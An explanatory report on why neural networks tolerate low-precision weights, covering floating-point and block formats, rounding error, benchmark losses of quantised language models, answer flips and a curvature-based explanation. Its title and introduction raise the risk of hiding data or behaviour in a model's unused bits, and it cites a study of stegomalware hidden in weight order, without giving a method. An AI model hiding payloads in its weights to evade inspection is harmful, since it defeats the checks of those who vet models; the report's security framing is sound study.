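# Why neural networks tolerate low-precision weights, and what can be hidden in the unused bits

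## What is a weight, and what happens when it is rounded?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, which determine what the network computes from an input such as a picture or a passage of text. Large language models have billions of weights, and computers usually store each one in 16 or 32 bits (binary digits).

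Quantisation replaces each number with the nearest, or otherwise most suitable, value from a small set, so that each number takes fewer bits to store. Digital audio uses the same operation. Most trained neural networks keep nearly all their performance at 8 or 4 bits per weight, and some still work at 1 or 2. Engineers use this tolerance to make models cheaper to run. It also raises a security question, because somebody can hide data or behaviour in the bits a network doesn't need, which may be most of them.

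### Weights, layers and loss

The smallest possible network has one input, one weight and one output. As an example, *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) multiplies an input of 2.0 by a weight of 0.5 to get an output of 1.0. Where several connections end at the same node, the network adds up the products. A node with weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and −0.49 and inputs 2, −1, 0 and −1 has an output of 0.62 + 0.12 + 0 + 0.49 = 1.23.

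A layer is a set of such nodes that take the same inputs. If W is the table of weights, with one row per node, and x is the list of inputs, the layer computes y = Wx + b, where b is a list of constants called biases. The product Wx is a matrix multiplication, and these multiplications make up nearly all the computation in running a large network. The network then applies a simple non-linear function to each result (a common one turns negative numbers into zero) and sends the output to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Engineers quantise both, and call any array of either a tensor.

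Training reduces the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. In each step, a forward pass computes the outputs and the loss for some training examples. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change for each weight if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

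This procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A network is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable weights than its task needs, so that many settings of the weights do equally well. For example, the line y = ax + c has two adjustable numbers, a and c. If the data consist of one point, y = 3 at x = 1, then every pair (a, c) with a + c = 3 fits perfectly. One such pair is (1.7, 1.3), and another is (2, 1), which uses only whole numbers. A second point at a different x leaves only one pair, which may well contain no whole numbers.

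### How a computer stores a number

An integer is easy to store: 8 bits have 256 patterns, and each pattern stands for one whole number. Fractions need a compromise, and the usual one is floating point, which is scientific notation in base 2. The computer divides the bits into a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, give the decoding rule as

value = (−1)^sign × 1.mantissa × 2^(exponent − bias),

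where the bias here is a fixed offset that makes negative exponents possible. (When the exponent field is zero, the leading 1 becomes a 0, which yields zero itself and a few very small values.) The exponent bits set the range of sizes that the format can express, and the mantissa bits set how finely it can distinguish numbers of similar size.

The weight 0.31 can be written as 1.24 × 2^−2. The 32-bit format FP32 has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits, enough for about seven significant figures. BF16, the 16-bit format in which many large models are trained and published, keeps the 8 exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits. It rounds the fraction 0.24 to the nearest 128th, which turns 0.31 into 0.3105. So even a "full-precision" model in BF16 has weights with only two or three reliable digits. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) found that networks for images,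 language and recommendation reached the same results in BF16 as in FP32, in the same number of iterations and with no retuning. The older 16-bit format FP16 does need retuning, even though it has 10 mantissa bits, because it has only 5 exponent bits, an early sign that range matters more than precision in neural networks.

Eight-bit floating point (FP8) comes in two versions, E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 and 2. The original proposal, *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022), recommended E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. A weight of 0.31 is 1.24 × 2⁻², and E4M3 rounds the 1.24 to the nearest eighth, 1.25, so the stored weight is 0.3125. The largest number E4M3 can represent is 448.

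At 4 bits one can simply list everything. The format E2M1 has the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives, which makes 15 in all. The gaps are 0.5 wide near zero and 2 wide at the top. Every floating-point format has this property: its values are dense near zero and grow sparser outwards. Integers are evenly spaced. INT8 offers the whole numbers from −127 to 127 and INT4 those from −7 to 7. (The bit patterns also allow −128 and −8. Chen and colleagues found that this extra negative value usually does no harm when a finished model runs, but that it skews the gradients in 8-bit training, so they drop it.)

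### The rounding rule

No whole number is close to 0.31 in any useful sense, so integer formats need a conversion factor. This is the scale, s, a number that a group of weights shares. For each weight w, the computer stores the integer

q = round(w / s)

and recovers the approximate weight as s × q. Neighbouring allowed values lie exactly s apart, so with integers the step, the distance between two neighbouring values, equals the scale. A common choice of s is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by the largest available integer, which makes the grid just wide enough for everything.

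For the four weights above and integers from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.49 / 7 = 0.07.

| Weight w | w / 0.07 | Integer q | 0.07 × q | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 4.43 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| −0.12 | −1.71 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| −0.49 | −7 | −7 | −0.49 | 0 |

With the inputs 2, −1, 0 and −1, the node now gives 0.56 + 0.14 + 0 + 0.49 = 1.19, compared with 1.23 before the weights were rounded.

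Rounding to the nearest value can never miss by more than half a step. The average error also has a simple formula. If the weights fall at no special place relative to the grid, the error e is equally likely to be anything between −s/2 and s/2, and the mean of e² over that interval is

(1/s) × ∫ e² de = (1/s) × (s³/12) = s²/12.

Here s²/12 is 0.00041, and the actual mean squared error of the four weights is 0.00033, which is about as close as we can expect with only four numbers. An extra bit roughly doubles the number of integers, which halves the step and cuts the mean squared error to about a quarter. The formula is an approximation that holds only while the step is small compared with the spread of the weights.

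### What one large weight does

If the weight −0.49 were −4.9 and the other three weights stayed the same, the scale would become 4.9 / 7 = 0.7. Divided by 0.7, the three small weights are 0.44, −0.17 and 0.1, which all round to zero. The large weight is still stored exactly, but for the same inputs the node gives 4.9 when it should give 5.64.

The large weight is an outlier, a value far larger than the others that share its scale. If we kept the old scale of 0.07 and cut the outlier off at the end of the grid, the three small weights would round as before, but −4.9 would become −0.49 and the output would be 1.19, which is much worse. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A larger scale reduces clipping, the error from values beyond the end of the grid, but increases rounding error everywhere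 else. More sophisticated methods can reduce this trade-off by changing the weights or the rounding itself, but the most basic remedy is to let fewer weights share a scale.

A tensor can have a single scale, one per channel (roughly, one per row of the matrix), or one for each short block of consecutive values. In a tensor of 1,024 weights, an outlier reduces the precision of the other 1,023 if they all share one scale, but only of the 15 others in its block if each block of 16 has its own.

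To measure how much this helps in practice, Chen and colleagues ran text through Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and recorded the weights, activations and gradients of its 224 linear layers. For each group of values they computed the crest factor, which is the largest absolute value divided by the root-mean-square. With one scale per channel, a quarter of the tensors had a crest factor above 11.97. That threshold fell to 2.96 with blocks of 32 values and to 2.39 with blocks of 16. The drop from 11.97 to 2.96 makes the integer grid about four times finer, as two extra bits would, while an 8-bit scale for every 32 values adds only a quarter of a bit per value.

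### Block formats and bits per weight

Shared scales also take up storage, so the fair measure of a format is its bits per weight, which is the total storage, including the scales, divided by the number of weights. *MXCode* (2026) calculates this as the width of one element plus its share of the scale, which is the scale's width divided by the block size.

In *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the MX formats, a family of block formats that several chip and software companies had agreed on as an open standard. In MXFP8, each block holds 32 FP8 numbers and one 8-bit scale. The scale is an exponent with no sign or mantissa, so it can only be a power of two. This format uses (8 × 32 + 8) / 32 = 8.25 bits per weight. MXFP4, the 4-bit member of the family, has the same block size and scale format but uses E2M1 elements, for a total of 4.25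 bits per weight.

NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit alternative. Its blocks hold 16 E2M1 numbers and one 8-bit scale in E4M3, which gives

(4 × 16 + 8) / 16 = 4.5 bits per weight.

The whole tensor also has one FP32 scale, which keeps the block scales within the range of E4M3. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this scale adds about two millionths of a bit per weight.

The finer scale is worth using because powers of two are far apart. The largest value in E2M1 is 6, so the ideal scale for the original four weights is 0.49 / 6, or about 0.082, and 0.31 becomes 0.33. The nearest power-of-two scales are 0.0625, which cuts off the largest weight, and 0.125, which puts that weight at 3.9, leaves the value 6 unused and turns 0.31 into 0.25. An E4M3 scale has three mantissa bits and can come within about 6 per cent of the ideal. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) explains that the waste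 is tolerable at 8 bits because E4M3 covers about 18 doublings in size, so losing one hardly matters, while E2M1 covers fewer than four.

| Format | Each number | Shared scale | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa bits | none | 32 |
| BF16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa bits | none | 16 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 sign, 4 exponent, 3 mantissa bits | usually one per tensor or large tile | just over 8 |
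| INT8 | integer, −127 to 127 | one per tensor, channel or block | 8 plus the scale's share |
| INT4 | integer, −7 to 7 | one per tensor, channel or block | 4 plus the scale's share |
| MXFP8 | FP8 | 8-bit power of two per 32 numbers | 8.25 |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 8-bit E4M3 per 16 numbers, one FP32 per tensor | 4.5 |

Whether the elements should be integers or floating-point numbers depends mostly on outliers. In the earlier group containing −4.9, E2M1 with an ideal scale of 0.82 rounds the weight 0.31 to 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. That is a large error, but a smaller one than with INT4, whose evenly spaced grid rounded the weight to zero. When a group has no outliers, the even spacing of integers loses less precision.

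Chen and colleagues compared integer and floating-point formats on 12 language models of 0.6 to 235 billion weights, quantising both weights and activations. They measured how far each quantised model's predicted word probabilities moved from those of the BF16 original. At 8 bits in blocks of 32, integers did better on all 12 models. At 4 bits, floating point did better on all 12, in blocks of both 32 and 16. Their theory explains the reversal by the crest factor. 8-bit integers do better when it is below 7.55, and typical blocks are well under that, while 4-bit integers need it below 2.04 in MX blocks and 2.39 in NVFP4-style blocks. But when they mixed the values in each block with a rotation that spreads outliers around, 4-bit integers in blocks of 16 did better on all 12 models. Hardware makers have largely committed to floating point, and these measurements make that choice look less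 clearly right than the makers' product sheets imply.

### What fewer bits save, and when the rounding happens

Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory. Rose's example is Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model with 80 billion weights that takes up 159.4 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. At 4.5 bits per weight, it would take up about 45 gigabytes. It would also run faster, because the processor has to fetch the model's weights to produce each new token (a word or piece of a word), and fewer bits take less time to fetch. Nagel and colleagues say that going from 32 to 8 bits reduces storage by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, since a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. How much of this a user sees depends on whether the chip has circuits for the format. Thinking Machines Lab's *End-to-End 4-Bit Training* lists NVIDIA's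 GB300 processor at 2.5 thousand trillion operations per second in BF16, 5 in MXFP8 and 15 in NVFP4. On that chip, NVFP4 uses 3.6 times fewer bits than BF16 and runs up to 6 times faster.

Rounding can happen during or after training, and results at the same bit-width can't be compared without knowing when it happened. Post-training quantisation rounds the weights of a trained model without retraining it. Quantisation-aware training uses rounded weights in the forward pass, so that gradient descent can adapt the network to the rounding. Low-precision training uses few bits for the matrix multiplications in both the forward and backward passes.

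Rouhani and colleagues show how much the rounding method can matter. They converted both the weights and activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier that predates large language models, to MXFP4. In FP32, the model classifies 77.4 per cent of test images correctly. Plain rounding reduced this to 42.4 per cent. A post-training method that uses a small sample of data to compensate for rounding errors reached 70.0 per cent, and a few rounds of quantisation-aware training reached 74.9 per cent.

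## How few bits per weight does a trained network need?

Four or five bits per weight are enough for most current language models, even without retraining after rounding. At 8 bits, the effects of rounding are hard to tell apart from ordinary numerical noise. Near 3 bits, small models lose much of their reasoning ability while larger ones lose little, and below 2 bits a model with 27 billion weights stopped working. These thresholds come from benchmark scores, which understate how much rounding changes a model because many individual answers change without moving the average.

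### Eight bits, and then less than one

The engineer Pete Warden reported in a 2015 essay, *Why are Eight Bits Enough for Deep Neural Networks?*, that he could run networks with 8-bit weights and intermediate results without noticeable loss. He usually trained them in full floating point and converted them afterwards, keeping only the long sums in 32 bits. His evidence was mostly his own experience with every application he had tried, plus one published paper. He wrote that almost every engineer he told believed him only after running their own tests. He had also seen signs that 6 or 7 bits could be enough.

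In *Deep neural networks are robust to weight binarization and other non-linear distortions*, Merolla, Appuswamy and colleagues (2016) trained an eight-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. At each training step, the program replaced every weight at random with +α or −α, where α was the largest absolute weight in the layer. The closer a weight was to +α, the more likely it was to become +α. After training, they went back to the unrounded weights and added random noise to each one. The network misclassified 8.12 per cent of the test images without noise, and 11 per cent when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.55α.

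To express this in bits, they used the formula for how much information a noisy signal can carry,

bits per weight = ½ log₂(1 + Q_w / Q_n),

where Q_w is the mean square of the weights and Q_n the mean square of the noise. At 11 per cent error the weights had only about 1.6 times the mean square of the noise, which gives 0.68 bits.

The figure of 0.68 bits per weight measures how much noise the network tolerated, and nobody stored a network in that little space. It also depends on the unusual training. An ordinary network that the team downloaded was far more sensitive to the same noise. The team also trained a network without any rounding, and its error was 11.35 per cent. The error rose to 14.92 per cent when they kept only the sign of each weight, and to 90 per cent, no better than guessing, when they rounded each weight to −α, 0 or α. Rounding to three values gave a higher error than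 keeping only the sign because every weight smaller in magnitude than half of α became zero.

Merolla and colleagues prevented most of this damage by clipping the weights to a narrow range during training. The clipped network had an error of 9.97 per cent before rounding and a little over 11 per cent after rounding to either two or three values. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, clipping made the network less accurate. The correct label was missing from its top five predictions for about 35 per cent of images, with or without rounding, compared with 28.1 per cent for an unclipped, unrounded network. So gradient descent can find networks that need very little precision, but it doesn't do so reliably unless the training method favours such networks.

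### Finished language models, from 8 bits down to 1

Most people who run a language model on their own computer download a version whose weights have already been rounded. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał tested several such versions of a 2026 model with 27 billion weights. They came from the company Unsloth as GGUF files, a common format for running models on personal hardware. He used three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions; and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. The BF16 original takes up 55 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so comparing the other files' sizes with it gives their true bits per weight.

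| File | Size (GB) | Bits per weight | Result compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 29 | 8.4 | Little difference on GPQA Diamond or IFBench |
| Q4_K_M | 17 | 4.9 | Little difference on any of the three |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 10.7 | 3.1 | Slightly lower on GPQA Diamond, clearly lower on Terminal-Bench, unchanged on IFBench |
| UD-IQ1_S | 6.2 | 1.8 | Below random guessing on GPQA Diamond |

The smallest file scored below random guessing because it often gave no answer. When Migdał let it reason for longer, its score dropped further because it more often ran out of tokens before answering. A slightly larger "1-bit" file scored about as well as guessing.

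His BF16 scores matched those the model's developer had published, which suggests that the set-up was sound. But a score near 70 per cent on 89 tasks has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly nine points either way, so the tests can't rule out small losses at 4.9 bits. The finding that 4-bit files hold up therefore means only that they don't lose very much.

These files use more bits per weight than their labels state. The "2-bit" file uses 3.1 and the "1-bit" file uses 1.8. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *ThinkBit*, found the same pattern in older Qwen3 models. File makers usually keep the most sensitive parts, such as the embedding (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) and the output layer, at higher precision. These parts make up a large share of a small model's weights. Unsloth's "2-bit" files of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion weights, use between 2.82 and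 3.62 bits per weight.

Sukthanker and Cameron ran all the files through the same tests, which makes them easier to compare than scores from separate publications. The table below gives their results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four answer options each, and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that the models solve with long written reasoning. It also includes two results from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*FidelityQ*, 2026), who rounded Qwen3-8B-Base, a version without the later training in conversation and reasoning. Their baseline, "Uniform grid", uses four evenly spaced values. Their own method, FidelityQ, fits the four values to each row of weights and then adjusts them to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's.

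| Model | Method | Bits per weight | MMLU, before → after | MATH-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GGUF Q4_K_M | 5.15 | 55.5 → 55.7 | 91.2 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GGUF Q3_K_M | 4.37 | 55.5 → 53.1 | 91.2 → 84.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GGUF Q2_K | 3.62 | 55.5 → 40.0 | 91.2 → 41.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GGUF UD-IQ2_M | 3.30 | 55.5 → 46.4 | 91.2 → 24.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GGUF UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.82 | 55.5 → 26.0 | 91.2 → 1.0 |
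| Qwen3-8B | GGUF Q2_K | 3.21 | 73.0 → 67.4 | 96.9 → 91.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | GGUF UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.54 | 73.0 → 59.2 | 96.9 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | GGUF Q2_K | 3.12 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 97.5 → 95.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | GGUF UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.42 | 77.1 → 65.2 | 97.5 → 85.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | FidelityQ | 2.01 (linear layers only) | 76.8 → 59.9 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Uniform grid | about 2 (linear layers only) | 76.8 → 30.7 | not tested |

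The number of bits per weight a network needs depends heavily on its size. The most compressed file of each Qwen3 model has between 2.4 and 2.8 bits per weight. At that compression, the model with 1.7 billion weights solves almost none of the MATH-500 problems, the one with 8 billion solves about a third, and the one with 14 billion solves 85 per cent, even though the largest model has the fewest bits per weight.

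The rounding method matters just as much at such low precision. Chen, Zheng and colleagues quote a result in which plain rounding to the nearest of four values, with a separate scale for each group of weights, raised the perplexity of an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, from 5.47 to 431.97. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A value of 5.47 means that predicting the next token is on average as uncertain as choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. FidelityQ reached 6.62 with the same number of values.

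Those 2-bit figures count only the linear layers, because FidelityQ leaves the embedding and output layer in FP16. Two other 2-bit methods also leave these parts at 16 bits, and Sukthanker and Cameron calculated that these methods need 4.25 bits per weight for the whole of Qwen3-8B, about twice the nominal figure.

Retraining lowers the limit further. Sukthanker and Cameron also tested PrismML's version of Qwen3-8B, which stores 1.13 bits per weight and still scores 71.8 on MATH-500. PrismML hasn't published how it trained the model, but the result suggests that the collapse of Migdał's "1-bit" files isn't a limit on what one-bit weights can do.

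### Answers that change while the score stays the same

In an informal test posted on NVIDIA's developer forum as *Qwen3.8-27B-MixedInt4-AutoRound*, one user compared Qwen3.8 27B with his own version, rounded mostly to 4-bit integers. The MMLU score fell from 83.5 to 83.1 per cent, while the score on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, rose from 72.9 to 76.1 per cent. The rounded model solved 43 more GSM8K problems than the original, but rounding is unlikely to have improved its mathematical ability. At least 43 answers changed from wrong to right, and an unknown number changed from right to wrong.

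Researchers call such changes flips. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) traces the term to work by Dutta and colleagues, who measured how many answers change in compressed language models whose accuracy stays the same. Suppose rounding turns 50 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 48 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which most people would call lossless, but nearly a tenth of the answers have changed. Someone who only wants a model of a certain quality can ignore this, but someone who ran safety tests on the original and then deployed the rounded version hasn't fully tested the model they are running.

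A finer measure compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. If the original gives token i the probability p_i and the rounded model gives it q_i, then

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For example, if the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the rounded model gives them 0.5 each, the KL is 0.020 nats. If the rounded model instead gives them 0.4 and 0.6, making the second token more likely, the KL is 0.081 nats. Doubling the shift in probability makes the KL about four times as large.

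In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the number of decisions flipped by rounding grew almost exactly as the square root of the KL divergence, up to about 0.25 nats, across several model families. This is expected, because a decision flips only if rounding shifts the probabilities by more than the margin between the two leading options. For small shifts, the number of decisions with a margin that narrow is roughly proportional to the shift, which is proportional to the square root of the KL. Halving the flips therefore requires cutting the KL to a quarter, and even a tiny KL can come with a noticeable number of changed answers.

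With plain rounding, models with 5 to 8 bits per weight stayed within that range. The median for 4-bit models was 0.108 nats, somewhat more than in the example where the favourite changed, and the worst reached 0.75. At 2 bits the rule broke down because 94 to 100 per cent of decisions had already changed, leaving few that could still flip.

### How much of the change is noise

Some of a network's answers would change even if we didn't round its weights any further, because computers also round the result of each calculation, which makes the outcome depend slightly on the order of the additions. BF16 has only eight significant bits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If we add 1 to 256, the result rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has no effect either. If we add the two 1s first and then 256, we get 258. Processors usually keep running sums in more bits than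 this, which makes the differences smaller, but they still cause some results to round to a neighbouring BF16 value.

Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters while testing whether hiding data in the order of a model's weights would damage the model. If you swap two nodes in a layer and make the matching swap in the next layer, the network computes the same function in exact arithmetic, just as a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. They shuffled the weights of several language models in this way, ran the original and shuffled copies on the same 500 Wikipedia sentences, and recorded each copy's most likely next token at every position. They then did the same with rounded versions of the models.

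| Change to the model | TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights): top token differs | TinyLlama: KL (nats) | Mistral 7B: top token differs | Mistral 7B: KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights reordered, still BF16 | 1.31% | 0.0006 | 1.39% | 0.0019 |
| Q8_0 (8 bits) | 2.40% | 0.0021 | 1.57% | 0.0010 |
| Q6_K (6 bits) | 5.40% | 0.0213 | 4.89% | 0.1028 |
| LLM.int8() (8 bits) | 6.78% | 0.0163 | 5.07% | 0.0094 |

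The figures for reordering are the worst of five random shuffles, but the average is almost the same. In TinyLlama the top token changed at about 1.3 per cent of positions, although the weights kept exactly the same values. When Wood and Stringer repeated the test in 32-bit arithmetic, the top tokens agreed at 100.00 per cent of positions and the KL fell to less than a billionth of a nat, so numerical error was the cause. The noise varies between models, and in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from OpenAI, shuffling changed the top token at 2.9 per cent of positions.

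Against this baseline, 8-bit weights look very good. In Mistral 7B, Q8_0 changed the top token only slightly more often than shuffling did, and its KL divergence from the original was lower. In TinyLlama, the 8-bit file exceeded the noise by only about one position in a hundred. The 6-bit files were clearly above the noise in both models. The bit width in a format's label is again a poor guide, since LLM.int8() changed more top tokens than the 6-bit file did. LLM.int8() rounds the activations as well as the weights, which probably explains much of the difference.

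Migdał mentions that many people on Reddit complain about all rounded models, including 8-bit ones. If those models do perform worse, the cause is more likely to be something else in the set-up than the rounding of the weights, at least for files like Q8_0. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Blagojevich and Sunderland describe a stricter test. They first measured how many answers changed when they restarted a model, switched to different software or altered the number of inputs processed together, then counted only the changes beyond that number as an effect of quantisation. Most published comparisons don't subtract this ordinary noise, so they attribute some of it to rounding.

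Numerical error can also make very small KL values unreliable. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard KL function in PyTorch, the most widely used software for neural networks. The function can return negative values for individual tokens, which is mathematically impossible, and it was least reliable for the rounded models closest to their originals. Other methods can go wrong too. In one experiment, a different method, run in BF16, led to four wrong layers being kept at high precision, which raised the true KL of the resulting model by 9.8 per cent.

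Wood and Stringer's figures for TinyLlama roughly fit the square-root rule. LLM.int8() had 28 times the KL of reordering and changed the top token 5.2 times as often, close to the square root of 28, which is 5.3. The 6-bit file of Mistral 7B is an exception, with an average KL 11 times that of LLM.int8() but slightly fewer changed top tokens. Its largest error in any single output value was also more than twice that of LLM.int8(), which suggests that a few positions with very large errors pulled up the average.

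### Where the damage falls

Chen, Zheng and colleagues found the same unevenness across individual tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B, with 2-bit weights and 4-bit activations, the worst tenth of the tokens accounted for 45 per cent of the total KL. These tended to be tokens that the original model had predicted with confidence. *Precision on Demand* (2026) seems to take the opposite approach, switching a small model to higher-precision weights at the steps where the low-precision version is uncertain. Both can be right, because an uncertain prediction flips easily, but a flip between two nearly equal options adds little to the KL and often does no harm, as when the model picks a synonym. A confident prediction rarely flips, but when it does, the KL is large and the new token is probably a mistake.

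A single mistake of this kind matters most in a long chain of reasoning, where every later step builds on it. In Sukthanker and Cameron's tests, Qwen3-8B at 3.21 bits per weight fell from 70.7 to 67.2 on average over seven short tasks, including common-sense questions and predicting the last word of a passage. Its score fell from 96.9 to 91.1 on MATH-500, and from 71.2 to 45.6 on problems from the much harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The model with 14 billion weights lost 2.7, 2.5 and 10.6 points respectively at a similar precision. On the seven short tasks alone, both compressed models would seem nearly as good as the originals.

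They could also choose the wrong file. For Qwen3-1.7B, the UD-IQ2_M file scores 6.4 points higher than Q2_K on MMLU but 17.3 points lower on MATH-500. Sukthanker and Cameron saw the same thing while developing their own 2-bit method, which involves further training. When they left out one or more stages, the average over the seven tasks stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but the MATH-500 score ranged from 28.4 to 37.0, compared with 43.0 for the full procedure. One training stage raised the seven-task average by 3.1 points while lowering MATH-500 by 4.5.

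Much of the performance that small models lose at low precision is lost because they fail to finish their reasoning. The BF16 version of Qwen3-1.7B finished 99.2 per cent of the time, while the "2-bit" GGUF files finished between 47 and 56 per cent of the time. The unfinished attempts looped or ran on until they hit the 32,000-token limit. This problem almost disappeared in the 14-billion-weight model, where several 2-bit versions finished more than 96 per cent of the time.

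Researchers disagree about whether rounding weights makes completed reasoning longer. Sukthanker and Cameron cite a study by Liu and colleagues that found no increase, and one by Lian and colleagues in which 3-bit and 4-bit models used more tokens. Migdał compared only tasks that both versions had solved, and his 3.1-bit version produced about a quarter more text than the original. The overall increase is probably larger, because the longest outputs are likely to be among the failures he left out. The extra text offsets some of the speed gained from smaller weights.

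Programming may degrade earlier than other skills as precision falls, but the evidence is weak. At 5.15 bits per weight, Qwen3-1.7B lost 0.2 points on the seven-task average and 8 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The HumanEval drop amounts to only 13 problems. One 2-bit version of the 14-billion-weight model scored 65.2 on the same test, compared with 57.3 for the BF16 original. Since scores can rise by about 8 points after such heavy compression, the 8-point drop could also be chance.

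The results for factual knowledge are more consistent. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues rounded Qwen3-8B-Base to 2 bits, its average score on five common-sense and science tasks fell by 7.3 points, but its score on MMLU, which depends more on what the model remembers, fell by 16.9. They also made two 2-bit versions of LLaMA-2-7B with the same method but different amounts and kinds of sample text for the final adjustment. These averaged 58.0 and 59.6 on seven tasks but scored 29.5 and 37.3 on MMLU, where the original scored 45.9 and guessing would give 25. The first version had lost most of the knowledge that MMLU measures. The gap between MMLU and the other tasks is much smaller at 3 bits. Qwen3-14B at 3.12 bits lost 3.3 points on MMLU and 2.7 on the average. Migdał noticed that an earlier model, Qwen3.6 27B, also lost knowledge before other abilities. It could still draw well when compressed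 to 12 gigabytes but kept most of its knowledge only down to about 16.

MMLU tests textbook material, which appears many times in the training data. It is a poor test of facts that appear only once or twice, which rounding probably erases first. The other common benchmarks, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, use short questions in English, so a rounded model can do well on all of them and still be worse than the original in less common languages or on long documents. Sukthanker and Cameron cite evidence that rounding affects long inputs differently from ordinary language tasks.

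With long inputs, the precision of the cache also matters. The cache is the memory where a language model keeps its intermediate results for all the earlier text. Migdał kept it at 16 bits throughout because users report that it tolerates rounding less well than the weights do. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues reduced the cache and the activations of their 2-bit Qwen3-8B-Base to 4 bits, its MMLU score fell from 59.9 to 47.6.

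## Why does rounding every weight do so little harm?

Rounding does little harm mainly because a trained network's loss hardly changes when its weights move a short way in a random direction. Under a few assumptions, calculus gives a formula for the damage, and for one language model with 8 billion weights the formula matched the measured damage down to about 3 bits per weight. Another common explanation is that rounding errors average out when a node adds up thousands of products, but this only helps when the products mostly reinforce each other. A third, also common, is that a large network has so many good settings of its weights that some must lie close to the rounding grid. Researchers have proved a version of this for random networks and calculated another for single nodes, but it remains a conjecture for large language models.

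### How much the loss should rise

Suppose rounding adds an error δ_i to each weight w_i. If the errors are small, a Taylor expansion approximates the new loss from the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ g_i δ_i + ½ Σ h_ij δ_i δ_j.

Here g_i is the gradient for weight i, and h_ij is the second derivative, which is how fast g_i changes as weight j rises. The last sum runs over all pairs of weights. The table of h_ij values is the Hessian, H. Its diagonal entries h_ii measure how sharply the loss curves when only weight i changes, and their sum is the trace, tr(H).

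We can ignore the gradient term for two reasons. First, training should end near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) points out that existing rounding methods assume this, although it is only approximately true of a real model. Second, the errors are about as likely to be positive as negative, so their contributions cancel on average. *Q-PACE* (2026) proves this for any random errors with a mean of zero. A single rounding can still raise or lower the loss slightly through this term.

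Ordinary rounding isn't random, so saying that its errors average zero is an assumption about how the weights fall on the grid. Rounding at random makes the expected error exactly zero. For example, a weight 4.43 steps from zero rounds to 4 with a probability of 57 per cent and to 5 with a probability of 43 per cent, which averages 4.43. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses this kind of rounding to remove the gradient term. However, random rounding has a mean squared error of s²/6, twice that of rounding to the nearest value.

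That leaves the curvature term. If the errors of different weights are independent, the product δ_i δ_j averages zero whenever i and j differ. The squares average s²/12, as before, where s is the step. So

expected rise in loss = ½ × (s²/12) × tr(H).

*Taming Sensitive Weights* (2024) derives the same link between rounding and the trace. *Towards the Limit of Network Quantization* (2016) had already expressed the damage from rounding as a sum over individual weights, ½ Σ h_ii δ_i².

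For example, the four-weight node from the start of the report had inputs of 2, −1, 0 and −1, and its output was 1.23 before rounding. If 1.23 is the correct answer and the loss is the squared error, each h_ii is twice the square of the input, so tr(H) = 2 × (4 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 12. With a step of 0.07, the expected rise in loss is ½ × 0.00041 × 12, or about 0.0025. The rounded node gave 1.19, so the actual rise was 0.04² = 0.0016. The third weight could take any value without affecting the loss for this example, because its input is zero.

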